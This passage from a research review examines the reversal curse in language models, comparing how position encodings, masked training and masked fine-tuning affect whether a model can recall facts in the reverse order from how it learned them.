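The second result depends on an assumption about the statistics of the network's vectors, which the paper describes as an idealisation and does not claim holds for real models.

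Researchers tested the account by training one-layer models on pairs of letters with the lowercase letter always first, such as d before D, in strings padded to a fixed length. The models then had to recover d when D came first. The table shows how the result depends on how the network encodes position.

| Position encoding | Forward, length 10 | Reverse, length 10 | Forward, length 20 | Reverse, length 20 |
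|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vector for each position, added to the token | 98.3% | 11.5% | 97.8% | 27.8% |
| RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% | 97.4% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

ALiBi encodes position by adding to each attention score a number that depends only on the distance between tokens, so reversing the order disturbs it least. With a learned vector for each position, the evidence changes with position, and much less of it carries over. A one-layer next-token model scored 0.00% in reverse at every length. On this account, BICO should also help because it treats later tokens as earlier ones, so a date three places to the right is handled like one three places to the left.

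Fine-tuning LLaDA on parent-child pairs stated in one order gave results consistent with the theory. The probability of the right name on the reversed question rose throughout training but stayed below the probability on the forward question.

The letter experiment contains no words for relations, so it tests only whether evidence from one position carries over to another. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain how a model learns the inverse of a relation, or when it should not reverse one. Taken literally, the theory implies that a one-layer model trained on "Alice likes Bob" would also lean towards "Alice" after "Bob likes".

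### What the model has to predict, and what it then stores

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared masked training and masked fine-tuning on the same facts and then examined the networks. Their benchmarks are the made-up relations and the nonsense comparisons used by Lampinen and colleagues, the invented celebrities, and the nonsense hierarchy. In each, the training data states many facts in both orders, so that a model can learn that the relation is reversible, but states the test facts in only one order.

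The experiments on made-up relations used small models trained from scratch, and those on the other relations used pretrained models. The masked model was BERT-Large, a 340-million-parameter model that Google trained to fill in hidden words. Masked fine-tuning used a 4-billion-parameter chat model from Google's Gemma 3 family, and next-token prediction used the same model without chat training.

| Benchmark | Next-token prediction | Masked training | Masked fine-tuning | Either masked method, never hiding the source |
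|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up relations | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The comparison between the two masked methods is not quite fair, since they used different models. The last column is the most informative. The source is the entity that comes first in the training sentence, such as Anya in her biography. Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated the training but never hid the source, so the model could always see it and never had to fill it in. It still saw text on both sides of every blank, yet its reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three benchmarks. Being able to look in both directions is therefore not enough. (They left the hierarchy out of this test because its sentences do not have one clear source to leave visible.)

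On the made-up relations, they also varied which parts of the sentence to hide. In masked fine-tuning, any version that sometimes hid the source produced some correct reversals. In masked training, the only version that worked reliably hid both the source and the target.

In a third test, they did the reverse and trained a masked model that always saw the target while filling in the rest, but never had to fill in the target itself. The model scored 0% on the plain forward question. In Anya's case, it had repeatedly used her birth date as a clue to her name but could not state the date. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning chat models may have a similar effect, because developers often train only on the answers. A fact that appears only in the questions might influence a model's answers without the model being able to state it.

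#### One fact or two entries

A model that answers in both directions might store the fact once, in a form that both questions can reach, or it might store it twice. To find out which, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the network's hidden states as it answered the forward question and the reverse question, then measured how far apart they were.

A fact and its reverse were far apart for both methods. In the masked model, a fact was about as far from its reverse as from unrelated facts. After masked fine-tuning, facts with the same source were closer together, but a fact and its reverse were not especially close.

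This alone proves little, because one state has to lead to "October 2, 1996" and the other to "Anya Briar Forger", so we would expect some distance between them even if they draw on the same memory. The researchers asked whether the two states differ in a consistent way. If the network had a general operation for reversing a fact, the step from a fact to its reverse might be similar for every fact, much as the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly matches the difference between "man" and "woman" in some word representations. They trained a simple classifier to tell these steps from steps between a fact and some other fact.

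The classifier could not distinguish a reversal from a step to an unrelated fact after masked fine-tuning, or from a step to another fact about the same source in the masked model. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that models trained with either method behave as if they had stored the two directions as separate entries.

The evidence has limits, which they partly acknowledge. The classifier can detect only linear patterns, so it could have missed a more complicated reversing operation, and the distances are averages over 20 facts. The result from never hiding the source supports the same conclusion and is easier to interpret, because it shows that the reverse answer depends on the model having practised that particular prediction.

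A further check rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that the model has merely learned that two entities go together. When the training text contains "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model with only a loose association would also complete "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". The repaired models did this 0% of the time. They had learned the reverse fact with the right relation. The one-layer theory of Jeon and colleagues does not explain this.

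That theory is consistent with the finding of two entries. It says that the forward and reversed sentences share stored evidence, but the shared evidence is what the date gives for the name, which is used to fill the blank on either side of the date. The evidence that the name gives for the date is a separate number, Y(date, Anya), just as it was a separate row in the sixteen-score model. Masked training fills in both numbers because it sometimes hides the name and sometimes the date, while next-token prediction on name-first text fills in only one.

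The identity bridge is a harder case. It trains the model to produce Alice's name, so it meets the condition that the model must predict the source, but it never trains the model to produce Alice from Bob. If Ma and colleagues' explanation is right, their model learns the reverse fact without being trained on it directly, and researchers could examine the model in the same way to see whether the two directions are linked.

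If the two-entry account is correct, a correction to one entry would leave the other as it was, as in the model-editing experiments.

### Do BERT-like models help?

Allen-Zhu and Li argued in 2023 that masked models such as BERT would not solve the problem. Golovneva and colleagues, including Allen-Zhu, went further and wrote that earlier work had shown such models do not mitigate the reversal curse. But in Coda-Forno and colleagues' test, BERT-Large named 86.4% of the invented celebrities from their descriptions.

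The two results probably measure different things. Golovneva and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li's companion paper as their source, and that paper is about forward retrieval. If a BERT-like model cannot state Anya's birth date after training on her biography, its failure to name her from the date is not evidence about the effect of direction. Such models may be poor at storing facts in a usable form, and that may be a good reason not to rely on them, but showing this does not test the reversal curse.

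The training also differed. Coda-Forno and colleagues started from a BERT that had already learned English and fine-tuned it for 100,000 steps on a small set of one-sentence facts, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned everything from the biographies.

Long names could make BERT's usual training inefficient in the second setting. This training hides each token with 15% probability, so it hides all three tokens of a three-token name only about once in 300 passes. Otherwise, the model can often use one part of the name to guess another. A diffusion model that hides a random share of the tokens on each pass, anywhere from none to all, hides the whole name about a quarter of the time, but it then often hides much of the date too.

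BERT also uses a learned vector for each position, the kind of encoding that carried over worst in Jeon and colleagues' one-layer models. The 86.4% result shows that this handicap isn't decisive in a pretrained model. It might matter more in a model that always sees the name and the date in the same positions.

Masked training can help a model name a person from their attributes. The masked model that Kitouni and colleagues trained on 10,000 biographies gave the full name from the birth date alone 68% of the time, while reverse training scored 0.0% on the same kind of question about 100,000 people. The two experiments used different numbers of people, but the gap makes sense because random masking often hides some of the attributes, which gives the model practice with incomplete descriptions.

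A direct test of the 2023 claim would be to train a BERT-like model on the 100,000 biographies and first check that it can state the birth dates. If it can, its score on naming the held-out people would show whether masked training of this kind helps with inverse search.
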